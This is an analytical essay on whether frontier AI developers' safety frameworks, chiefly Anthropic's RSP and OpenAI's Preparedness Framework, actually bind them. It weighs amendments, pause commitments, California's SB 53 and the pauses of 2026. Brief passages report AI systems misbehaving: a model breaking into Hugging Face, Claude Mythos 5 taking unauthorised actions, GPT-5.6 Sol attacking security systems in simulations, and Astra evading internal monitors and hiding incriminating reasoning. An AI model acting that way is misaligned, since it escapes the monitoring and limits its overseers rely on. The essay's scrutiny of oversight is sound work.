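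The most disputed evidence is a 2023 comment by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. A critic had complained that the RSP did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment and accused the critic of not having read the policy. After version 3.0 came out, he said he had only meant that the text was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. He also said people should now have less confidence in the theory behind such policies.

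Hubinger's defence is a fair reading of that one exchange, since a rule can be clear and still be open to amendment. But according to Mowshowitz, Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause. That is a prediction about the company's behaviour, and it makes sense only if he expected the commitments to survive until they became burdensome. A prediction market that Habryka set up on the question had fallen to about 0% by the time Mowshowitz wrote.

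Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks Hubinger's comment is a poor example but accepts much of the wider complaint. He says the first RSP and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this was poor judgement, including on his part. He adds that no version of the policy explained what "commitment" meant in a document Anthropic expected to amend. Karnofsky agrees that the company is responsible for the impression, but says he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom.

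Better labelling might have prevented some of this. The early critique *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* proposed renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and explaining at the start of each one what it was and wasn't. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that its pause commitment was binding.

Anthropic probably did not breach the text of its policy by replacing it, because it had reserved the right to do so and followed its amendment procedure. But a company can make promises through its staff as well as its documents. Habryka's account and Thomas's admission are good evidence that Anthropic's employees encouraged people to expect the commitment to last, and the company gained goodwill and recruits from that expectation. People who relied on that expectation still have a legitimate complaint.

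The policy led Anthropic to build classifiers and improve its security, so Yudkowsky's view that it was always empty goes further than the evidence. He was right about the pause by his own standard, which is to judge promises only by how things end up. Even Mowshowitz, one of the harsher critics, concludes from Anthropic's history that having softly binding commitments, and treating a breach as serious, was very good for safety, and he regrets their loss for that reason.

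Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and the pause significantly hurt the company. His promise became relevant that November, when Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### Pause pledges at other companies

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Seven outside experts had graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to early June. One reviewer noted that OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements based on what competitors did. The institute also found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had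 backslid on its own commitments.

The reviewers still gave Anthropic's safety framework the highest grade, a B−, but one of them said the company's retreat had undermined such frameworks "across the board". The institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. Axios cautions that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Those views are more relevant to the grades than to the finding that the pledges became weaker, which anyone can check against the published texts.

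The finding covers four developers, so it is better evidence about how durable these pledges are than Anthropic's case alone. One company's character can't easily explain something that happened at all four. Anthropic's retreat may have made it easier for the others to follow, but companies facing the same competition could also have weakened their pledges independently.

The finding gives little support to the argument from amendment. The four companies differed in how open they were about their changes. Meta, for example, disclosed its loosening plainly in its changelog, whereas Google DeepMind made some of its changes much less visibly. Both the open and the quiet revisions weakened the companies' promises to pause, so a company's openness about a change is a poor guide to how long its promises will last.

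### Force and durability in Anthropic's case

The best evidence that the old RSP had force concerns ASL-3, the part of the policy that most clearly improved safety work. Anthropic met that standard at what it calls reasonable cost, and it has promised to maintain those safeguards under the revised policy. The promise it removed mattered mainly for the higher levels, where Karnofsky reports little urgency and considerable pressure on the company's judgement. The main effect of that promise was to make it awkward for Anthropic to admit how capable its models were.

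Anthropic did its work on jailbreaks under a policy that threatened a pause, but its removal of the pause promise is not evidence that the promise produced that work. If Karnofsky is right that a public goal with support from the top was mostly responsible, Anthropic could have had much the same benefit without the threat.

The amendment is better evidence that the pause commitment had become burdensome than that it was binding, but it adds little to Karnofsky's own account of the pressure over capability findings. That account would be just as informative if Anthropic had kept the old policy, although he might not have published it then.

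The evidence on durability is less favourable. Anthropic removed the promise before it had ever stopped a model, when the company's leaders thought the most demanding thresholds might be only two years away. Nobody can know what Anthropic would have done if it had reached them under the old text. But Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, and he expects a company that adopted such a promise for appearances to abandon it once it clearly begins to hurt the company. If he is right, sincere and insincere developers would both have dropped the promise, and people who relied on it to stop a dangerous model would have been disappointed.

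## Amendment as protection against an accusation of breach

On the cover reading of open amendments, a developer usually decides to do something its framework forbids before it considers changing the text. It would act against the clause anyway, and it amends the clause first so that nobody can accuse it of breaking its word.

The words "whatever happens" distinguish this from a more charitable reading, in which the developer treats the clause as its rule until the board changes it. If the board refused the change, a developer that treated the clause as its rule would comply, even if reluctantly, while one that only wanted protection against an accusation of breach would go ahead anyway.

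In the earlier example, waiting costs the developer $30 million and amending the clause costs $5 million. We can extend the example by adding the harm the developer expects from an accusation of breach, allowing for the chance that nobody notices the breach.

| Expected harm from an accusation | If the board will amend the clause | If the board refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $5 million | Releases without amending | Releases |
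| $5 million to $30 million | Amends, then releases | Releases and accepts the accusation |
| More than $30 million | Amends, then releases | Waits |

The cover reading describes the middle row. Developers in the bottom row behave the same way if the board approves the amendment, but the clause would have stopped them if the board had refused. (A developer that would obey the clause out of conviction also waits if the board refuses, whatever an accusation would cost it.) An open amendment therefore suggests that an accusation would have cost this developer more than $5 million, but it doesn't show whether the cost would have exceeded $30 million.

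### The old-text test

The old-text test is useful to apply before asking whether a developer amended a commitment to protect itself. It checks whether the developer's conduct after the amendment would have breached the previous text. If not, the amendment did not protect the developer from any accusation of breach over that conduct, though the developer might have been preparing for something it hadn't done yet.

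If the answer is yes, both the cover reading and the charitable one remain possible, because developers that take their clauses seriously also amend them to do what the old wording forbids. The test can therefore count heavily against the cover reading but can't establish it.

The test should also cover what the developer did before the amendment, because new wording excuses only later conduct. For example, when Anthropic published version 2.0 of its RSP in October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished a round of tests three days late. It had also replaced some of the tasks in its autonomy tests, though the old policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for.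 Version 2.0 lengthened the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin.

Anthropic reported these lapses itself, which it would hardly have done if it amended only to avoid accusations. But the lapses were small, so admitting them did it little harm and probably made it somewhat more credible. The two 2025 amendments that critics connect with the release of Claude Opus 4 are harder to judge.

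### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed with ASL-3 protections. It could not rule out that the model needed them, and under the RSP it had to treat such a model as if it had passed the threshold. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed what ASL-3 security had to protect against.

The change was to a footnote about insiders. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised controls only against "basic insider risk", meaning risk from insiders without access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded every insider who had lasting access to those systems or could request temporary access. On 13 May the standard probably still covered an engineer who worked with the weights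 and wanted to sell them, but from 14 May it did not.

Anthropic announced the change openly. On its web page it called the change "a minor revision", which understates it, but it also described both the old exclusion and the new one, and posted a redline. It gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to lead to than a theft, and it thought few employees could steal the weights anyway. For models that could automate junior research work, it was mainly worried about the model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

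The argument about weapons is reasonable, but the one about research is weaker, since a rival or a foreign government could gain a lot by stealing a model that does the work of junior researchers. Both arguments would have been just as good in March, when Anthropic had last revised the policy, so they don't explain why it acted in the week before the release.

The old-text test is inconclusive here because outsiders don't know how well Anthropic could have stopped an engineer with access to the weights. The timing suggests that Anthropic's controls fell short of the old wording, or that it wasn't confident it could show they met it. But a gap in the permanent controls would not necessarily have been a breach, because the old text allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated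 network. "Most insider risk" is also vague enough that a company could leave out a small group of staff and still claim to have covered most of it.

The protection an amendment gives also depends on when the old standard began to apply. If Anthropic concluded before 14 May that it could not rule out the ASL-3 threshold, its security at that point had to meet the old wording. The new footnote could not excuse a shortfall between then and 14 May, however short that period was.

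In Karnofsky's account, staff disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated insiders, which makes the amendment look more like a clarification. But the RSP already had a rule for unintended ambiguities. Anthropic would act on the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and would aim to clarify the text in the next update. So it could have privately adopted the narrow reading, released the model and clarified the footnote months later. Outsiders would have had great difficulty detecting a breach, so Anthropic's decision to amend first is some evidence that people there wanted the text to be right before they relied on it.

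Employees would have found it easier to accuse Anthropic of a breach. The policy let staff report noncompliance anonymously, and Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. It also promised to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic may therefore have wanted protection against accusations, but mostly from its own staff and a reviewer it had hired. That protection is useful only if people inside the company expect it to follow its policy.

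### A later accusation about cloud providers

Six months later, Anthropic used the amendment to answer an accusation. Habryka pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that the ASL-3 standard covers corporate espionage teams, and that Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that a team at one of those companies, with an executive's backing, would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights and could extract them without much difficulty. He thought the arrangement was incompatible with the policy as written, though not especially reckless.

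Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did everywhere else. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May amendment dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky also said that the amendment put this threat outside the policy's scope.

That defence requires "insiders" to include people who work for other companies. Karnofsky cited an official US definition of insider threats that he thought supported this reading. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, or contractors at most. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while the readers he had consulted expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.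 However, the footnote refers to access to the systems that process the weights, which is a much wider category. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version.

The previous wording would not have supported the same defence, because an Amazon executive stealing the weights for Amazon would not be a "state-compromised" insider. Anthropic would have had to rely on its other arguments, such as that its cloud security was adequate or that such a theft was improbable.

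The amendment thus gave Anthropic a defence against the accusation of breach, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic intended it to. A company drafting a defence of its cloud arrangements would have mentioned cloud providers. Anthropic instead left the key word undefined, and half a year later had to persuade sceptical readers that it meant something most of them had not expected. This suggests that Anthropic reinterpreted the amendment later rather than planning it as a defence.

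### The promise to define ASL-4

The other amendment concerned Anthropic's commitment in the first RSP, from 2023, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". As *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* explains, this meant that before training ASL-3 models, the company had to publish the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and the tests that would give early warning of them. The idea was that Anthropic should not build a model at one level of danger without knowing how it would recognise the next.

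Anthropic had not published those warning tests when it released Claude Opus 4. A spokesperson told the publication Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and referred to the October 2024 revision. In that revision, Anthropic narrowed the term ASL, which had also referred to kinds of model, to mean only sets of safeguards, and stopped specifying its tests in advance. But according to the changelog in version 2.2, Anthropic dropped the promise itself on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before the release. It wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

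The March entry on Anthropic's web page described "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced. Obsolete at first reported that the version history did not flag the removal, and later added that a redline linked from the same page did discuss it. That discussion is presumably the March changelog entry, reproduced at the end of the version 2.2 redline, since Anthropic lists no redline for version 2.1. Anyone who wanted to find out in May what had happened to the promise would have had to open the redline for a different revision.

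After the article appeared, Anthropic also replied that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. This is partly right, since version 2.2 contains a threshold for substantial help to state weapons programmes, and Anthropic expected a model that reached it to need ASL-4 safeguards. But Anthropic said it would describe those safeguards in a later update, and the policy doesn't include the kind of warning tests the company had promised.

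Releasing Claude Opus 4 would probably have breached the 2023 text, though not very seriously. Anthropic must have had some way of testing for ASL-4, because it announced that it had ruled out the need for that standard. It could also argue that it had not "reached" ASL-3, since it had applied the protections as a precaution. But it had failed to publish the definitions and tests in advance, so outsiders could not hold it to them.

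The amendment may also have come too late to fully protect the company from an accusation of breach. The company had promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one, and a model released in late May was probably already in development when the company made the amendment at the end of March.

The spokesperson cited the October revision instead of the March one, which suggests that Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise was not to protect itself from this criticism. If it had been, its press office would presumably have known which revision to cite. A less charitable explanation is that the spokesperson chose October because a change made seven months before a release looks less suspicious than one made seven weeks before.

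### When breaking a framework is unlawful

Neither amendment can have been a response to California's law on safety frameworks, which the governor signed in September 2025. But since that law took effect in January 2026, developers have had a new reason to amend clauses they would otherwise have ignored.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must write, publish, implement and "comply with" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If they materially change it, they must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. They must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether they are following the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney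 general enforces these duties through civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher.

The law makes it hard for a developer to quietly ignore a clause of its framework. With each new model, the developer has to publish a summary of the steps it took to fulfil the framework. If it skipped a step, its only options are to admit this, omit the step or misdescribe it, and the last two may themselves be violations. Employees who report violations have legal protection against retaliation.

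Loosening a clause is much easier. The law does not require a regulator's approval, a waiting period, a good justification or advance notice, and a developer has 30 days after a change to publish it. (Anthropic's own rule in version 2.2 was stricter and required the company to publish changes before they took effect.) A developer that wants to do something its framework forbids can therefore usually avoid a violation by changing the framework first.

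OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how useful an amendment would be. If OpenAI had written its narrower reading into the framework the day before the release, with a sentence or two of justification, critics could have complained that it had weakened the commitment, but they would have had much more trouble accusing it of breaking California's law.

The penalty is so small that it will rarely make a developer comply. In the example above, an extra $1 million would persuade a developer to amend the clause instead of ignoring it only if the developer already expected an accusation to cost between $4 million and $5 million. The developer would wait only if it expected the accusation and the fine together to cost more than $30 million. But if the clause is obscure and amending it costs $200,000, the fine could be enough to make the developer amend it. A finding that the company had broken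 the law might also do far more damage than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish frameworks and follow them, according to Gallagher. According to Zhu, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must reassess their frameworks at least once a year. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

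Zhu objects that a developer can satisfy both California and the EU with a general description of its changes, because neither requires it to list every commitment it altered. He found no sign that developers had become more open since California's duty took effect, though the revisions are too few to establish much. Lawmakers have given developers a reason to amend before acting but little reason to make the amendment easy to understand.

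Under such laws, an amendment may show that the developer was bound by the statute rather than by its promise. The ban on misleading statements has a similar effect. A developer that leaves a promise on its website after it stops intending to keep it may be misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. This gives it a legal reason to delete the promise when its intentions change, whether or not the promise ever affected its conduct.

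### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

Anthropic has reduced its legal exposure under the RSP by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's law took effect. The framework is designed to meet the law's requirements. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the RSP because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic wrote it to be easy to follow.

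There is a reasonable case for separating detailed promises from legally enforceable ones. A company that might face penalties for missing its own targets will set lower targets, so a policy without legal force can be more ambitious. But the separation also means that Anthropic can break its detailed promises with the least risk, and that the enforceable ones require less of it.

If Anthropic's legal duty to comply covers only its compliance framework, ignoring the RSP would not by itself have violated that duty, and Anthropic had less legal need to remove the pause commitment in version 3.0. Anthropic also began work on the revision in early 2025, months before California passed its law. The argument that the amendment shows only the force of the statute is therefore weaker for the RSP than it would be for a company with a single framework.

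It doesn't disappear, though. The California Legislature defined a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the RSP seems to fit that definition too. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies regardless of which document a company chooses as its official framework. By January 2026 many people at Anthropic knew that the company was preparing to drop the pause commitment, so its lawyers may have welcomed the commitment's removal.

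Outsiders can't apply the old-text test to the compliance framework. Zhu found that its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal where it publishes the document, so readers can't check the changes it describes against the old wording. In the same period, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from the RSP to the compliance framework and did not mention this in its account of version 3.0.

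### Fear of an accusation

Defenders of the argument from amendment have a good reply to the cover reading. A developer needs cover only if an accusation of breach would hurt it, and people can make that accusation only because the developer made the commitment. If the developer goes to some trouble to avoid the accusation, the clause had at least some effect on its behavior, even if the cover reading is correct.

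This is correct, but the concession is small. In the example, a developer in the middle row loses $5 million to the clause but releases the same model on the same day as it would have without it. The clause has force only in that it costs the developer money, and it doesn't make anyone safer.

The reply is more persuasive if the fear is strong. The public has little reason to care whether a developer delays a dangerous model out of conscience or fear. If an accusation would cost more than $30 million and the board can't or won't amend the clause, fear is enough to make the developer delay. But amending the clause removes most of what the developer feared.

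How much protection an amendment gives depends on the critics. If they treat loosening a clause just before acting against it as no better than a breach, an amendment gives no protection and developers have no reason to seek one for that purpose. The reaction to version 3.0 left the developer partly protected, since an amendment is a defense against the charge that it violated the text, but a much weaker defense against the charge that it encouraged people to expect something else.

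A developer that fears an accusation of breach also behaves differently from one committed to the clause's purpose. The fearful developer wants a defence it can state, so it will take most care where others can check. It may satisfy a requirement to "review security before release" with a two-page memo, while a developer that wants a secure model will keep looking for weaknesses after the memo is done. After a bad experience, the fearful developer is also likely to write vaguer clauses, since nobody can accuse it of breaching a promise to do what is "appropriate". California's law may encourage this by penalising developers that break specific promises but not those that never make any.

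Fear of being accused of breach can still lead a company to do useful work. Under the RSP in early 2026, if a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic had to develop a case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level but admitted that it was becoming difficult to be sure. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than the previous one. The report protected Anthropic in case its judgment was wrong, but it also gave outsiders much of the analysis that the clause was meant to produce, so the clause did some good whichever motive was stronger.

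The preparations for ASL-3 are harder to attribute to fear of an accusation alone. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had begun implementing the standard before any model required it, because it expected that one soon would. If it had only wanted to avoid an accusation of breach, it could have loosened the rules on jailbreaks in May 2025 when it loosened the footnote on insiders. Instead it built the defences that the jailbreak rules required and narrowed the insider requirement, which it considered less important. This suggests that the policy guided Anthropic's work until staff disagreed with it or found it too difficult.

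### Telling the two readings apart

Since motives are hard to observe, outsiders have to judge an amendment by its circumstances. The table lists what to look for when a developer loosens a clause.

| Observation | Favours cover | Favours a clause that the developer followed until it amended it | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing relative to the trigger | An amendment once the release is already settled | An amendment long before any model is near the threshold | An amendment shortly before a release |
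| Old-text test | Conduct that also breached the old text before the amendment | Conduct that the old text would have allowed | Conduct that would have breached the old text only after the amendment |
| Time and effort | A quick change, with no work towards the old requirement | Serious work towards the old requirement before giving it up | A long process spent mostly on wording and publicity |
| The notice | A loosening described as a clarification | A plain statement that the clause now requires less, when few people would have noticed | A plain statement about a famous clause |
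| What replaces the clause | Nothing, or a goal nobody can check | A checkable requirement that could still stop a release | A duty to publish reports |

Even an honest developer may need to amend its rules shortly before a release, because that is usually when it tests the model, learns most about its dangers and discovers that some of the rules are badly designed. Timing, which critics tend to rely on most, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a developer amended a rule to avoid an accusation of breach. An early amendment doesn't prove good faith, because a developer that plans ahead can change a rule long before it would break it. Whatever the motive, late amendments have the drawback of leaving outsiders less time to object.

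Failing the old-text test is also consistent with both readings, for the reason given earlier. Time and effort are useful mainly if outsiders can find out how the developer spent them.

The wording of the notice is more informative. A developer protecting itself against an accusation of breach needs to publish the new text, but it doesn't need to point out what it has given up. Anthropic did this fairly well for the change concerning insiders, stating the old and new exclusions side by side. It did less well with the ASL-4 promise, recording the removal in the policy's changelog but leaving it out of its web page. Its openness about the pause commitment counts for less, because everyone would have noticed that change anyway.

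The text that replaces the clause is probably the best evidence for deciding between the readings. A developer that fears accusations has little reason to give its critics a new way to show a breach, so a replacement that is specific, checkable and capable of stopping a release is good evidence against the cover reading. None of the three Anthropic amendments clearly meets all three conditions. The line in the insider footnote is more precise than before, but outsiders can't check which side of it Anthropic's controls fall on. Anthropic could easily keep the promise to reconsider thresholds without changing anything. Outsiders can check whether the reports introduced in version 3.0 appear, but a report can't stop a release unless somebody acts on it.

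The most useful evidence would be a record of the amendments that a board refused. If the developer delayed a model after a refusal, the case would belong in the bottom row of the first table, and if the developer went ahead anyway, it would belong in one of the other rows. Developers could publish these refusals in their changelogs without revealing much about their models.

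## Pauses in 2026 and what the frameworks required

Stopping work because a clause requires it is better evidence of the clause's force than any amendment. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on new models for safety reasons. OpenAI's framework contained an instruction to halt development at the time, while Anthropic had already deleted its commitment to pause. Comparing the two cases helps show how much of this restraint came from written rules and how much from the companies' judgment at the time.

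### What OpenAI had to do at "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force in August 2026, has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the upper one, Critical, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. It also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

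If a model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified any when it published the framework, and the appendices describe safeguards only for the lower threshold, High. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

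The instruction is less demanding than it sounds. OpenAI could end the halt by writing down a standard, without building anything. It would then still have to meet a more general requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development as well as before release. OpenAI also listed the instruction among its "safeguard guidelines", and did not explain whether "further development" covered all work on the model or only work that would make it more capable.

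An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to treat a model as having reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group, though the board of directors may reverse it. The same process applies to changes to the framework. So unless the board intervenes, one person can decide that a model is Critical, that its safeguards are sufficient, or that the framework should change.

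### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's first pauses came before it suspected that Astra, its next major model, might be Critical. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links this two-week pause to the break-in. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the break-in.

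The pause connected with the threshold began on 7 August. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and required monitoring for all uses involving tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

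Some Astra training met the new controls and went ahead. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was indeed Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later.

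OpenAI reported that the restraint caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

OpenAI based its decision to release Astra largely on its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests when OpenAI removed its production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first.

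OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating reasoning and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. A stricter judge might have delayed the release over these results, since monitoring was one of the safeguards. But the framework had no detailed Critical standard that outsiders could check the results against. OpenAI set the requirements and judged that Astra met them, all within four weeks of first suspecting they would be needed.

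### Whether OpenAI followed the old text

The old-text test compares what a developer does after an amendment with the wording before it. OpenAI had announced an amendment by the time it released Astra but apparently had not made one, so the old text still applied and OpenAI could not cite new wording to defend itself against an accusation of breach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical two weeks later, it still linked to the April 2025 version. A replacement does not seem to have appeared by early December.

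The release complied with the old text if OpenAI was right that its safeguards were sufficient. It is harder to judge whether the training OpenAI allowed in August complied. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have halted all work on Astra as soon as it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and resumed only when it had specified a Critical standard.

OpenAI could point out that it did not formally find that Astra had reached the threshold until 1 September, by which time it had stronger safeguards in place. Alternatively, it could argue that the controls it announced on 7 August were the Critical standard, so any halt could end on the day it began. The company's announcements of 7 and 18 August and 1 and 3 September don't mention the instruction to halt, so it is unclear which defence it would choose.

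OpenAI's actions better fit a milder part of the framework, which requires additional safeguards during development for models the company forecasts will reach Critical. Stopping only the work that lacked those safeguards is a natural way to comply, so the framework may have guided OpenAI even if the instruction to halt did not. The threshold clearly had some effect, since OpenAI gave Astra's possible Critical rating as its reason for the extra monitoring and the strictest security. OpenAI handled this case better than that of GPT-5.3-Codex six months earlier, when it read an inconvenient requirement as not applying.

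OpenAI paused and then began rewriting the rule, which does not necessarily show that the clause had force but was not durable. The company had planned since 2025 to update the framework before any model became Critical, so the update was late. It also had a good reason to revise the text, unrelated to escaping a burden. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports its chief scientist's admission that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Rules that depend on capability thresholds offer little protection against that mistake.

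OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures were part of a broader tightening of standards. Whether the new framework will be stricter depends on what replaces the instruction to halt. The clause will have failed its first serious test if OpenAI removes it and adds nothing that could stop a later model, but replacing it with a demanding Critical standard would make it more useful. There is also some doubt about who would apply it. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company says the team remains.

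### Anthropic's pauses without a commitment to pause

Anthropic paused some of its work at least twice in the nine months after it deleted its commitment. The first time, it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models.

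Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the second pause in an essay on 30 November. It did not follow an incident. CNN reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but the Associated Press reported a delay in training (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

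*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's account of the delay in full. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. That will probably delay the model's release too, but it is not the same as holding back a finished model.

Amodei writes that Anthropic "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He does not cite the RSP in this passage. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

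The RSP still contains a few conditional promises to delay highly capable models, one of which applies when no rival will soon have such a model. Amodei would have trouble invoking that promise, since he says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's delay therefore looks like a new decision rather than one the RSP required.

Anthropic's pause resembles an if-then commitment, because the company set a condition for training and is waiting until it meets that condition. But it set the condition when it already had a good idea of how much it would lose by waiting, whereas its 2023 commitment was supposed to hold even if the loss turned out to be much larger than expected.

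People disagree about how much Anthropic will lose from the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that it will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says he thinks this figure is slightly too low, but points out that Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway, in which case it lost little by waiting.

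Investors did not seem alarmed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, eleven days after a stock market debut that followed an $81 billion share sale. The rise could have had other causes, but it makes it hard to argue that the pause has hurt the company.

Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong only if a long pause significantly hurt Anthropic, so he has little to retract yet. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that does the company real harm, and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

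Lifland attaches more importance to another of Amodei's announcements. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. But unlike a single delay, which can rest on one decision, the waiting period is worth much only if Anthropic keeps to it with model after model, including when a rival is ahead.

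### Separating rules from judgement

Anthropic paused even though no commitment required it to, so a commitment was not necessary for that amount of restraint. A commitment could still be useful, because it matters most when it requires a pause that the developer would rather not make.

| | The developer would pause anyway | The developer would rather continue |
|---|---|---|
| A clause requires a pause | A pause is little evidence about the clause | A pause is strong evidence that the clause had force |
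| No clause requires a pause | A pause shows that restraint did not need a clause | The developer continues, and a clause might have stopped it |

OpenAI would probably have held back some work in August whatever its framework required. It had already paused training after the break-in, even though the break-in was not a capability threshold. Anthropic is a rough comparison because it had no commitment to pause but still stopped some training for several weeks after its own incidents that summer. Two companies are too few to settle the matter, and their incidents differed, but OpenAI's clause is not needed to explain a pause of this kind.

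The break-in weakens the pause as evidence that the clause determined OpenAI's conduct, because OpenAI might have paused anyway. Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that the clause was decisive and that it made no difference, and that OpenAI would certainly have paused if it was decisive. If there was an 80% chance that OpenAI would have paused without the clause, the pause raises the probability that the clause was decisive from 50% to only 56%. If that chance had been 20%, as it might have been without the break-in, the probability would have risen to 83%.

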